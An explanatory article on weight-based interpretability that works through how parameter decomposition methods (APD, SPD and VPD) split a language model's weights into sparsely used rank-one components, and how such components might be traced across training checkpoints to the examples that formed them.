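# Decomposing a Neural Network's Weights Across Training Checkpoints and Tracing Components to Training Examples

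## Weights, checkpoints and the question of what training builds

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Parameter decomposition, one of its newer branches, splits a network's weights, the numbers set by training, into many simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers often save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. In principle, researchers could decompose these checkpoints too, see when each piece appeared, and look for the training examples behind it. The parts needed for this exist separately, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have put them together. One difficulty is that "the training examples behind it" can mean several different things.

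### From a loss to a checkpoint

A neural network passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Weight matrices do most of the computation in each layer. These are rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the incoming list to produce the outgoing one. Between the matrices are simple nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The activations change with each input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a language model with 67 million weights. That is tiny by current standards, but the model's four layers still contain 24 matrices, and the larger ones have 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.4 million each.

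Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, the loss on a piece of text is low when the model gave high probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One training step draws a batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

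new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

Most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient and carry over momentum from earlier batches, so their steps differ somewhat from those of plain gradient descent. In plain gradient descent, each example's share of a step is well defined because the average gradient is a sum over examples.

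A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one step of training. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint from a later one gives the weight difference, which is the sum of all the changes made to the weights between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits public series of checkpoints with making systematic work on training possible. Its main example is Pythia, a family of language models trained on an openly available text collection called the Pile.

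### Reading one direction, writing another

The usual building block of a decomposition is a rank-one matrix, the product UVᵀ of a write vector U and a read vector V. Given an input x, it computes a single number, the dot product of V and x, and outputs U scaled by that number. Whatever comes in, the output lies along U. Two such pieces, A and B, can add up to a matrix W:

```
    A            B            W
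 [ 2  2 ]    [ 0   0 ]    [ 2  2 ]
 [ 1  1 ]  + [ 1  −1 ]  = [ 2  0 ]
```

A reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1). B reads (1, −1) and writes (0, 1). On the input (1, 1), A's dot product is 2 and its output is (4, 2), while B's dot product is 0, so B contributes nothing. On (1, −1), A contributes nothing and B outputs (0, 2). The entries of W don't show these separate contributions. For example, the bottom-right entry is the sum of 1 from A and −1 from B, but the resulting 0 looks like a missing connection.

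Ablation means removing a part to see what it did. To ablate B, we drop it from the sum or multiply it by a number between 0 and 1. Dropping B leaves the output on (1, 1) unchanged and reduces the output on (1, −1) to zero. Ablating an activation is less clean because the experimenter has to choose what to replace it with, such as zero, an average or a random value. Ablating weights doesn't require this choice, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as an advantage.

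Another way to split W is by its columns, into one rank-one piece that reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 2) and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (2, 0). These also sum to W, but each of the two inputs above now needs both pieces. If the network's actual inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), A and B give a simpler description because they use fewer pieces per input. The decomposition methods are based on a similar preference. They call a rank-one piece of a single matrix a subcomponent. A parameter component, which should hold one whole mechanism, can combine several subcomponents from different matrices.

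A matrix with two rows and two columns can need more than two pieces because of superposition. Networks can store more features (properties of the input that they track) than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap a little. For example, a network can represent three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Reading along one arrow gives 1 when its own feature is present and −0.5 when either of the others is, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.5. This works as long as the features seldom occur together. A layer that handles three features in two dimensions may need three read vectors, so Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns.

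### Decomposing activations or decomposing weights

Most interpretability work so far has decomposed activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder learns a sparse stand-in for part of a layer that predicts the part's output from its input. Both have found many features that people can recognise. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, describes activations as the inputs and outputs of computations, not the computations themselves. The full paper also objects that the stand-in functions have a different form from the network's own, which makes it hard to relate what they describe to the weights that do the computing.

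The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats a transcoder as a special case of the same read-and-write scheme. It also argues against weight decomposition on the grounds that W can be split in several ways, and the weights alone do not determine which split matches anything the network does. It proposes learning activation features and weight pieces together, so that each constrains the other.

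For the study of training, though, weights have an advantage that does not depend on this dispute. Gradient descent changes weights, so an update and a weight component are objects of the same kind. Suppose a training example feeds (1, 1) into W and the correct output is (5, 2), where W gives (4, 2). With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds this matrix to W:

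```
 [ 0.1  0.1 ]
 [ 0    0   ]
```

Multiplying the update entry by entry with A and summing gives 0.4, and doing the same with B gives 0. The example changed A's write vector from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) and left B unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest doing this with real gradients, to describe each update as strengthening, weakening or modifying existing subcomponents, plus whatever falls outside them. They list this as future work and report no results.

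An activation feature cannot be compared this directly with a training update. In the 67-million-weight model, a feature of the main activation stream is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, while an update is a change to millions of weights. Linking the two requires a further derivative, that of the feature's strength with respect to the weights, and its value depends on the inputs chosen. Activations at different checkpoints may also occupy different bases, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. Each weight keeps the same position throughout training, so one checkpoint can always be subtracted from the next. However, a component found at step 10,000 may not reappear at step 20,000, and matching components over time is a separate problem.

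All of this assumes that the weights contain mechanisms to find. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if gradient descent writes mechanisms directly into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Three questions, and three meanings of "created"

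Decomposing a network's weights across checkpoints combines three questions: which mechanisms the network has, when each one formed, and which training examples formed it. The finished network alone does not show when a mechanism formed. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an algorithm persists through training while the parts that implement it change. They also note that ablating a part of the final model shows only that the behaviour needs that part at that checkpoint. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to when a mechanism formed. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic can build the general solution gradually, over a long period when their accuracy on unseen problems barely changes.

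The third question is ambiguous. "This example created that component" could mean any of the following:

1. The example pushed the weights that way. When the network trained on it, its gradient moved the weights along the component, as in the calculation with A.
2. The component would be weaker without the example. This is a claim about a training run that did not happen. Repeating the run without the example tests it directly, and influence functions estimate the answer from gradients and curvature.
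3. The component is used on the example. Ablating it there changes the output.

Use of a component is the easiest thing to observe, but it is the weakest evidence of where the component came from. Once A has learned to give (5, 2) on the input (1, 1), further examples of that kind use A without changing it, because the error and the gradient are both zero. A network also uses its components on sentences that were never in its training data.

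An example can also push a component that doesn't depend on it. If a hundred training examples all have the target output (5, 2) for the input (1, 1), each one that arrives before the error is gone pushes A. Without any one of them, A would still end with the same write vector, (2.5, 1), perhaps a step later. A component can also depend on an example that never pushed it, if that example helped build some earlier piece on which the component relies.

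Something like the hundred-examples case happens in real training runs. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used influence functions to find the training examples that mattered most for induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If A B appeared earlier in a text, these heads raise the probability of B after the next A. Chen and colleagues then repeated a stretch of training with the gradients of those examples blocked, at most 10% of the data, and the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating the examples made the heads form sooner, while random changes of the same size had little effect. Yet the altered runs eventually reached comparable scores. Whether the heads "would be weaker without" those examples therefore depends on the training step, so the claim needs to specify one.

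Removing a whole subject can have a more lasting effect. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which O'Brien and others filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The experiment shows that this knowledge depends on a category of documents, but it does not identify which weights hold the knowledge in an unfiltered model.

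### How far each question has an answer in late 2026

Work on the first question has gone furthest. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks with a small error. A year later, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their language model into roughly 10,000 live subcomponents, of which about 205 matter at an average position in a text. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. The computation required is a large part of the obstacle, and decomposing a series of checkpoints multiplies it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation by recovering only the components needed to process chosen inputs. Recovering the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the styling code of web pages, took about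 7% of the computation used for the model's published decomposition.

Researchers have charted fairly well when mechanisms form during training for attention heads and activation features. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, for example, induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Almost no one has studied the same question for sparsely used weight components. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) tracks weights over time by applying singular value decomposition (a standard factorisation into perpendicular directions) to the updates between checkpoints. This expresses every update as an exact sum of fixed directions whose amounts vary over training. But the method chooses directions by how well they account for the movement of the weights, and doesn't require that only a few inputs need each one. The closest anyone has come to combining tracking over time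 with sparse decomposition is an unreviewed blog post, *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026). It factorised the weight differences between three training stages of a 13-billion-parameter model and ran a full decomposition on one fine-tuned checkpoint, stopping at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000. At best, this work attributes a change to a stage of training, without linking it to particular examples, and it is too preliminary to treat as a finding.

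On the third question, the retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues provide causal evidence, but only for two types of attention head in models of 14 to 160 million parameters. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) criticizes the approach for finding influential examples without doing much to explain what they have in common, though Chen and colleagues did notice a lot of repetitive material such as LaTeX and XML. For weight components, only use, the third meaning of "created", appears to have a published measurement in a language model. Push has so far only been proposed. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have retrained a network to find out which examples its weight components depend on.

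## How one checkpoint is decomposed into sparsely used components

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose a checkpoint using adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps the checkpoint's weights fixed and trains the subcomponents' read and write vectors, along with a separate network that predicts which subcomponents each input needs. It tests these predictions by weakening or removing the subcomponents predicted to be unnecessary and measuring how much the output changes. The method is called "adversarial" because an optimiser searches for the removals that would change the output most.

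### Four requirements

Bushnaq and colleagues treat a set of parameter components as candidate mechanisms only if it meets four criteria. The components must add up to the network's weights. As few as possible should matter on any one input, and any subset that includes those components should be enough to produce the network's output on that input. Each component should also be simple, using as little computational machinery as possible.

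Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network could count as one component. Requiring that any set containing the important components should suffice rules out a less obvious failure. Suppose someone makes a separate component for every text in the training data, choosing its weights so that it alone reproduces the network's output on that text, and marks it as important only there. They then add one leftover component, never important, which makes everything sum to the original weights. Only one component matters on each text and the outputs are perfect, but the result is a lookup table, made without examining how the network works.

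The lookup table fails because the components invented for other texts interfere when they are also switched on. In a real decomposition, if one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should still work on both. Otherwise, explanations of single inputs could not be combined into an explanation of the model.

### A masked pass, step by step

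VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

```
W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ
```

The Delta-component, Δ, is the part of W that the subcomponents miss. Including it makes the parts sum exactly to W, even early in the run, when U and V are still far from their final values. The experimenter chooses the number of subcomponents, C, in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each matrix between 512 and 3,584 subcomponents, 38,912 in total, and they advise choosing too many rather than too few. The surplus subcomponents end up with an average causal importance near zero, usually with a sharp gap between their values and those of the subcomponents in use.

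Next, the predictor network gives every subcomponent a causal importance g at every position in the text. A g of 1 means the output needs the subcomponent at full strength, and a g of 0 means removing any amount of it should make no difference. The predictor is a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, and receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at all positions, including later positions that the language model cannot access. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses.

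A predictor that large could probably work out the right output by itself, and one might worry that it would pass the answer along through g. But g only sets a lower limit on the strength of a subcomponent. The actual strength, the mask m, also depends on a number r that the predictor doesn't control:

```
m = g + (1 − g) × r,   with r between 0 and 1
```

If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and if g is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1. A g of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a subcomponent is off, which makes it hard to hide a computation in the pattern of zeros. The Delta-component always has a g of 0, so the network has to work with any amount of it included.

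VPD then multiplies each part by its mask, adds the parts up to a new matrix W′, and runs the network with W′ in place of W. The masks differ between positions, so in effect each token passes through slightly different weights. The last step compares the network's original probabilities for the next token, p, with the probabilities q from the masked run, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

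```
KL = Σ p × log(p / q)
```

The sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

The earlier example, W = A + B, shows all of this at once, with nothing left over for Δ. On the input (1, 1), only A contributes. Suppose the predictor gets this right, and r happens to be 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B:

```
A:  g = 1,  m = 1 + 0 × 0.6 = 1
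B:  g = 0,  m = 0 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

W′ = 1 × [ 2  2 ]  +  0.3 × [ 0   0 ]  =  [ 2    2   ]
         [ 1  1 ]           [ 1  −1 ]     [ 1.3  0.7 ]

W′ × (1, 1) = (4, 2)
W  × (1, 1) = (4, 2)
```

The bottom row of the matrix has changed from (2, 0) to (1.3, 0.7), but the output is the same. If the two outputs are scores for two possible next tokens, the tokens get probabilities of 88% and 12% either way, so the KL divergence is 0.

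On the input (1, 0), the output depends on both parts. A gives (2, 1) and B gives (0, 1), and their total of (2, 2) makes the two tokens equally likely. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives B a g of 0. B still stays at full strength when r is 1, so the output doesn't change. When r is 0, the output drops to (2, 1), the probabilities shift to 73% and 27%, and the KL divergence is 0.12. The divergence averages about 0.04 over all values of r. Training reduces it by raising B's g on such inputs or by changing the subcomponents.

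Using g itself as the mask would be simpler, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that training can then easily reach almost perfect outputs. They consider this a form of cheating, since the subcomponents would only have to work in the one combination that the predictor picked for each input, which is the same weakness that the lookup table relies on.

### Why one search is random and the other is not

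Ideally, VPD would try every value of r for every subcomponent. Since there are infinitely many, it tries two kinds, each with its own loss term:

```
L_stochastic   =  average KL, with r drawn at random from 0 to 1
L_adversarial  =  average KL, with r chosen to make it as large as possible
```

These tests have to detect subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose E reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 0), while F reads (0, 1) and writes (−3, 0). On the input (1, 1), E gives (3, 0) and F gives (−3, 0), so their sum is (0, 0). Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed every supposedly unimportant part at once would treat both as unimportant. Removing only E, however, changes the output to (−3, 0). Under VPD, the first output is 3 × (mask of E − mask of F), which stays at 0 for all r only if both have a g of 1.

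The method penalises importance, so splitting this matrix into E and F incurs an unnecessary penalty on (1, 1). E and F sum to a rank-one matrix that reads (1, −1) and writes (3, 0), and this matrix outputs zero on (1, 1). Kept as one subcomponent, it has no importance on that input, whereas E and F are both important if kept separate. The strict test therefore favours a better choice of parts as well as labelling them correctly.

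Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two subcomponents can do a job alone, the network can lose either one but not both. Giving one a g of 1 and the other a g of 0 satisfies the test. A subcomponent can therefore have a high g on an input, and count as important, even though removing it alone wouldn't change the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges that its definition differs from the usual notion of causal dependence in this way, and refers to language models in which other parts make up for a removed one.

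Random values of r are enough to expose a pair like E and F, since the two masks differ by a third on average, but they are much worse at exposing many small errors that add up. Suppose there are a hundred supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and half add 0.1 to some output while the other half subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the total by about 0.3, while an adversary that keeps all the positive ones and removes all the negative ones shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without adversarial training, an adversarial search could find values of r that gave a higher reconstruction loss than random values did.

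VPD keeps the random term as well. Without it, the optimisation tends to stall early, and it can improve results on the worst cases while worsening them on ordinary ones. For both terms, VPD masks a random number of the 24 matrices at each position and leaves the others unchanged, so the amount of the network disturbed varies.

The adversary adjusts each r by gradient ascent. It computes how the error changes with r, moves r in the direction that increases the error, and clips it to between 0 and 1. It takes three of these steps for every training step of the decomposition. VPD processes 64 texts at a time, and each position in each text has its own r for every subcomponent. Each r carries over to the next batch, where it applies to the same position in a new text.

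That restriction is deliberate, because an adversary that could fit r to each text would be too strong. In a network with superposition, unused circuits still add small amounts of noise to the output, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. As in the example of the hundred subcomponents, such an adversary could ruin the output of a good decomposition by keeping only the noise of one sign. Bushnaq and colleagues care more about masks that do damage on many texts. For example, someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the same subcomponents on every input, and that choice is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text.

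Letting r carry over saves computation, but the decomposition could get the adversary stuck, so that it no longer finds the worst masks and the loss looks better than it should. For evaluation, the researchers therefore start a new adversary on each batch, make it use the same r on all the texts, and give it more steps. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how many steps a decomposition should withstand.

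### Paying for importance, frequency and leftovers

If VPD had only the two terms above, the predictor could give every subcomponent a g of 1. All the masks would be 1, the outputs would be nearly perfect, and nobody would have learned anything. The importance term prevents this by charging for every g above zero:

```
L_importance  =  (1 / number of positions) × Σ gᵖ
```

The sum covers all positions and subcomponents. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0.4 during the run. At p = 2, a g of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the sum, which makes the early optimisation problem smooth. At p = 0.4, the same g adds 0.16, so the term comes closer to counting the subcomponents with any importance. The term's weight relative to the other terms is among the settings that need the most care, because the decomposition collapses and reproduces the output poorly if the weight is too large, and too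 many subcomponents matter at once if it is too small.

The importance term does not favor separating two unrelated mechanisms that fit into one rank-one matrix. Suppose the first number in a layer's input is nonzero only in French text, and the second only in computer code. One mechanism reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), while the other reads (0, 1) and also writes (1, 0). Their sum reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 0), so it still has rank one, and it can do both jobs because the two inputs are never active together. If each mechanism matters at 15 positions in a batch, the importance term counts 30 whether they are separate or merged.

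Bushnaq and colleagues noticed signs of this in some of their decompositions. A single subcomponent would take part in two unrelated computations, one when its dot product with the input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network in which 64 rank-one circuits could collapse into eight subcomponents without any increase in the importance term. Their solution is to charge extra for frequent use:

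```
L_frequency  =  (1 / number of positions) × Σ gᵖ × log₂(1 + s)
```

Here s is the sum of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the batch. If the French and code mechanisms are kept separate, each has an s of 15, and the total is 2 × 15 × log₂ 16 = 120. If they are merged, the total is 30 × log₂ 31, or about 149. Keeping them separate now gives the lower total. Splitting a single mechanism in two doesn't lower the total in this way, because both halves would still matter everywhere the whole did.

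The logarithm is loosely justified by description length. Writing down a subcomponent requires rounding its numbers, and the rounding error does harm at every position where the subcomponent matters. Subcomponents that matter more often therefore need more precision, and the extra bits grow with the logarithm of how often they matter. Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the formula mostly by trial and error, are not confident that it is the best choice, and have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

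The last term keeps the Delta-component small:

```
L_Delta  =  (1 / number of weights) × Σ Δ²
```

If B wrote (0, 0.9) instead of (0, 1) after training, Δ would have a bottom row of (0.1, −0.1) and this term would be 0.02 / 4 = 0.005. In theory VPD doesn't need this penalty, because Δ always has a g of 0, so the masks already test whether the network can do without Δ. But the masks never reduce the error to exactly zero, and Δ, unlike a subcomponent, can have any rank. Without the penalty, some of the network's computation might stay in Δ, where the decomposition wouldn't explain it.

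In the published run, the total loss was:

```
L  =  0.5 × L_adversarial  +  0.5 × L_stochastic
      + 0.0002 × L_importance  +  0.0001 × L_frequency
      + 10,000,000 × L_Delta
```

The last coefficient looks extreme only because L_Delta is an average of tiny squared values and equals 0.0000024 at the end of the run. The researchers say the coefficient's exact size hardly matters.

After a short warm-up on L_Delta alone, the run took 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens. That came to about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the language model processed in training. Each step involved several passes through the model and one through the much larger predictor.

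### From full-size components to rank-one pieces

VPD is the third in a series of methods from an overlapping group of researchers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., January 2025) introduced the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Each APD component is a vector covering all of the network's weights, so that it can describe a mechanism that doesn't line up with a single neuron, attention head or layer.

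APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input, based on how the output would respond to a tiny change in the weights. It then selects components for a whole batch at once, keeping a fixed number k with the largest estimates. One loss term trains the selected components to reproduce the network's output, another trains all components to sum to the network's weights, and a third pushes each component towards low rank.

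APD worked on toy models but was unlikely to work on larger ones. Splitting the 67-million-weight model into 10,000 full-size components would take 670 billion numbers. The user also has to guess k, and APD finds the right answer only for a narrow range of guesses. Components outside the top k receive no gradient, so training can't correct a wrong estimate that excluded one. Wrong estimates are likely because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component entirely. For example, where a function has flattened out, the gradient is close to zero even if the component helped the function reach the flat region.

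*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published in June 2025, addressed these problems with a method called SPD. It replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices, so each subcomponent of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 2.4 million. It also replaced k and the gradient estimates with the learned causal importance g and random masks. The masks usually leave even a subcomponent with a g of 0 partly on, so it still receives gradients. Finally, SPD dropped the penalty on rank, which had shrunk the components and so worked against the requirement that they sum to the weights.

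Most of VPD is already present in SPD, but SPD's predictor was much simpler. Each subcomponent had its own tiny network, which received only the dot product of that subcomponent's read vector with the input. Such a network can't take into account what happens in later layers, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* already raised the possibility that this would be necessary. SPD also ran one additional pass per matrix to mask the matrices one at a time, which takes a lot of compute in a deeper model. When the researchers tried this approach on language models, they ran into the problems that led them to add the adversary and the frequency term.

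### What the toy models showed

Researchers can check a decomposition most directly on a network whose mechanisms they already know. The simplest example here is a network that compresses a list of mostly zero inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. Its weight matrix has one column per input, and a column only matters when its input is nonzero, so the correct decomposition has one rank-one component per column. Singular value decomposition can't find these components because it gives too few, at most two when five inputs are compressed into two dimensions.

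A harder model must compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each function is spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many functions. Other versions split the neurons across two or three layers.

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | Right directions, 89% of the true length | Right directions, 99% of the true length |
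| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | Right directions, 94% of the true length | Right directions, 101% of the true length |
| The same two models with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Found the columns and the identity matrix |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | 100 input components, 100 output components | 100 input components, one large output component |
| The same task over two layers | As above, with more mixing of functions | As above, across both layers |
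| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | As above, across all three layers |

The identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is a test for feature splitting, a known problem of activation-based methods. A transcoder trained on a linear map can keep finding narrower and more numerous features as its size increases. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the two-dimensional identity matrix and used two, the fewest that can sum to it. Using more would not have helped, since they would still have had to sum to the same matrix.

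Braun and colleagues also tested whether APD's components computed the 100 functions separately. They repeatedly removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error was large if they didn't. However, some components also partly computed a second function, so removing a supposedly irrelevant one sometimes increased the error.

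The two methods give different decompositions of the matrix that carries the results out of the neurons. APD found 100 components in it, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that are nearly all important on every input, which amounts to one component of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* concludes that APD's result is wrong because k was badly chosen, and notes that SPD's result reproduces the model more cleanly. That may well be right, but the researchers had been unsure beforehand what the correct answer was, so the toy model can't count as an independent check for this matrix.

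SPD's result also depended on the weight given to the importance term. When the weight was too high, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had. The values of g then fell well below 1 and the error rose, which gave the researchers grounds to reject the result. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to an implementation detail that had allowed masks to go slightly below zero. Researchers can notice such problems on a toy model because they have some expectation of what the answer should be. SPD's results on the deeper toy models also varied with the random starting values.

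VPD has no comparable recovery scores. Its developers used toy models while tuning the adversarial loss, but in their paper they evaluate it on a language model, whose true mechanisms are unknown.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, either because its rank is higher than one or because it involves several matrices. In the toy models, the researchers could see which ones belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues group them by description length. They start with every subcomponent in its own group and look for mergers that reduce this cost:

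```
cost = Σ s × (log₂ k + α × rank)
```

The sum runs over all k groups, and s is the number of positions at which a group matters, meaning that at least one of its members has a g above 0.01. Each time a group matters, it takes log₂ k bits to identify it among the k groups, plus an amount proportional to its rank for the matrices one has to examine. The constant α sets the balance between these two terms.

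Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and two rank-one subcomponents each matter at 100 positions, 80 of which they share. Described separately, they take 200 × (10 + α) bits. Merged, they form a rank-2 group that matters at 120 positions and takes 120 × (10 + 2α) bits. Merging takes fewer bits if α is below 20, ignoring the tiny saving from having one group fewer. If they shared only half of their positions, α would have to be below 5.

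The algorithm merges groups until only one is left, choosing with some randomness among the lowest-cost merges so that it doesn't get stuck with an early mistake. It then returns the groups from the point where further merging stopped reducing the cost.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. The clustering also groups only subcomponents that matter at the same position, which is a serious gap for attention because attention moves information between positions. An induction head, for instance, may use one subcomponent at the earlier token and another at the current one, and the clustering would never group them together.

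Grouping the subcomponents after training also makes the masks stricter than they need to be. Two subcomponents that belong to one mechanism should be removable together, but VPD requires the network to tolerate removing each one separately. It is unclear whether this does much harm in practice, and future methods might avoid it by forming the groups during training. The researchers found individual subcomponents easy enough to interpret that they rarely used the groups, so most of what they report is about subcomponents rather than whole mechanisms.

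## How well the components describe a trained language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained their own language model on part of the Pile. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights. They did not decompose the remaining weights, which belong to a table that turns tokens into activations and activations back into token scores.

At the end of the run, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The 205 with a causal importance above zero at an average position are about 2% of the live ones, or eight or nine per matrix. The second layer needs far fewer than the others:

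| Layer | Live subcomponents | In use at an average position |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 |

### What the sparse description loses

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well so few subcomponents reproduce the model by measuring its loss on held-out text while masking the subcomponents in several ways. They left out the Delta-component. The last column below gives the point in training, as a share of the total computation, at which the original model had the same loss.

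| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each subcomponent at strength g | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

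An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 12%. At a loss of 2.94, it is about 21% lower than at 2.71. Random masks probably do better because they leave each unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average, so many small contributions partly remain. The figure of 205 subcomponents per position applies to the row with a loss of 2.94, which keeps only those subcomponents.

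The training percentages look much worse than the losses because training has diminishing returns. The model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, and the remaining 88% lowered it only to 2.71. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 is a much larger model with a different training history, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

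Errors of this size make it hard to compare checkpoints. The model's loss had already fallen to 2.84 by 27% of training, so the second half of training lowered it by less than 0.13. Random masks add about that much error to the final model alone. If a researcher decomposed the model halfway through training and again at the end, and compared only the average loss, the error could hide everything the model learned in between.

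A late change can still be obvious on the inputs it affects. For example, a mechanism that lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.002, but its effect on those tokens would be far larger than the typical error. Someone studying late learning should therefore choose the inputs in advance and measure the decomposition's error on them at both checkpoints. The decomposition preserves the full weight difference, since the subcomponents and the Delta-component always sum to the exact weights. But a late change could end up in the Delta-component, or in subcomponents with a g of zero, where the decomposition doesn't explain it.

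Average loss can also understate how much a masked model differs from the original, because better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions counts both as errors. It averaged 0.24 on held-out text under random masks, even though this test masked only some of the matrices at a time.

### How much robustness to demand

The errors grow much larger when an optimiser chooses the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues had an optimiser search for the worst masks on 128 texts, using the same masking choices for all of them. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps the masked model therefore gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the optimiser can only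 weaken or remove what the decomposition treats as unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the ablations someone might realistically perform and the texts they might use. They don't want complete robustness, since an adversary can exploit the harmless noise of unused circuits. By this standard, the decomposition is robust enough if realistic ablations are unlikely to be harmful, and a few surprising inputs may be tolerable if the model behaves as expected on the vast majority. They don't claim to have met the standard, and they are unsure whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the model. They suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

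The standard seems sensible for removing one component at a time. But a checkpoint study might remove every component that formed after a certain step, and removing such a large, systematically chosen set could do more harm than removing a random one. To check this, the researcher would need to remove that set on texts where it should be unimportant and measure how much the output changes.

In one of the paper's case studies, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 55% after the text "< u , v". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that still makes this prediction. Using causal importance directly as the mask, they found a set of 14, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. A search that included the adversary returned a far larger set, and even for the shorter text "< u" it kept 162 subcomponents. The set of 14 left out most of what the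 prediction depends on, but it did contain important parts, since removing just two of them from the original model lowered the bracket's probability to about 5%.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. Both transcoders replace the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. The features of a per-layer transcoder write only to their own layer's output, while those of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss increased. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active pieces, whether they counted pieces per module, pieces per MLP or the total number of weights in use.

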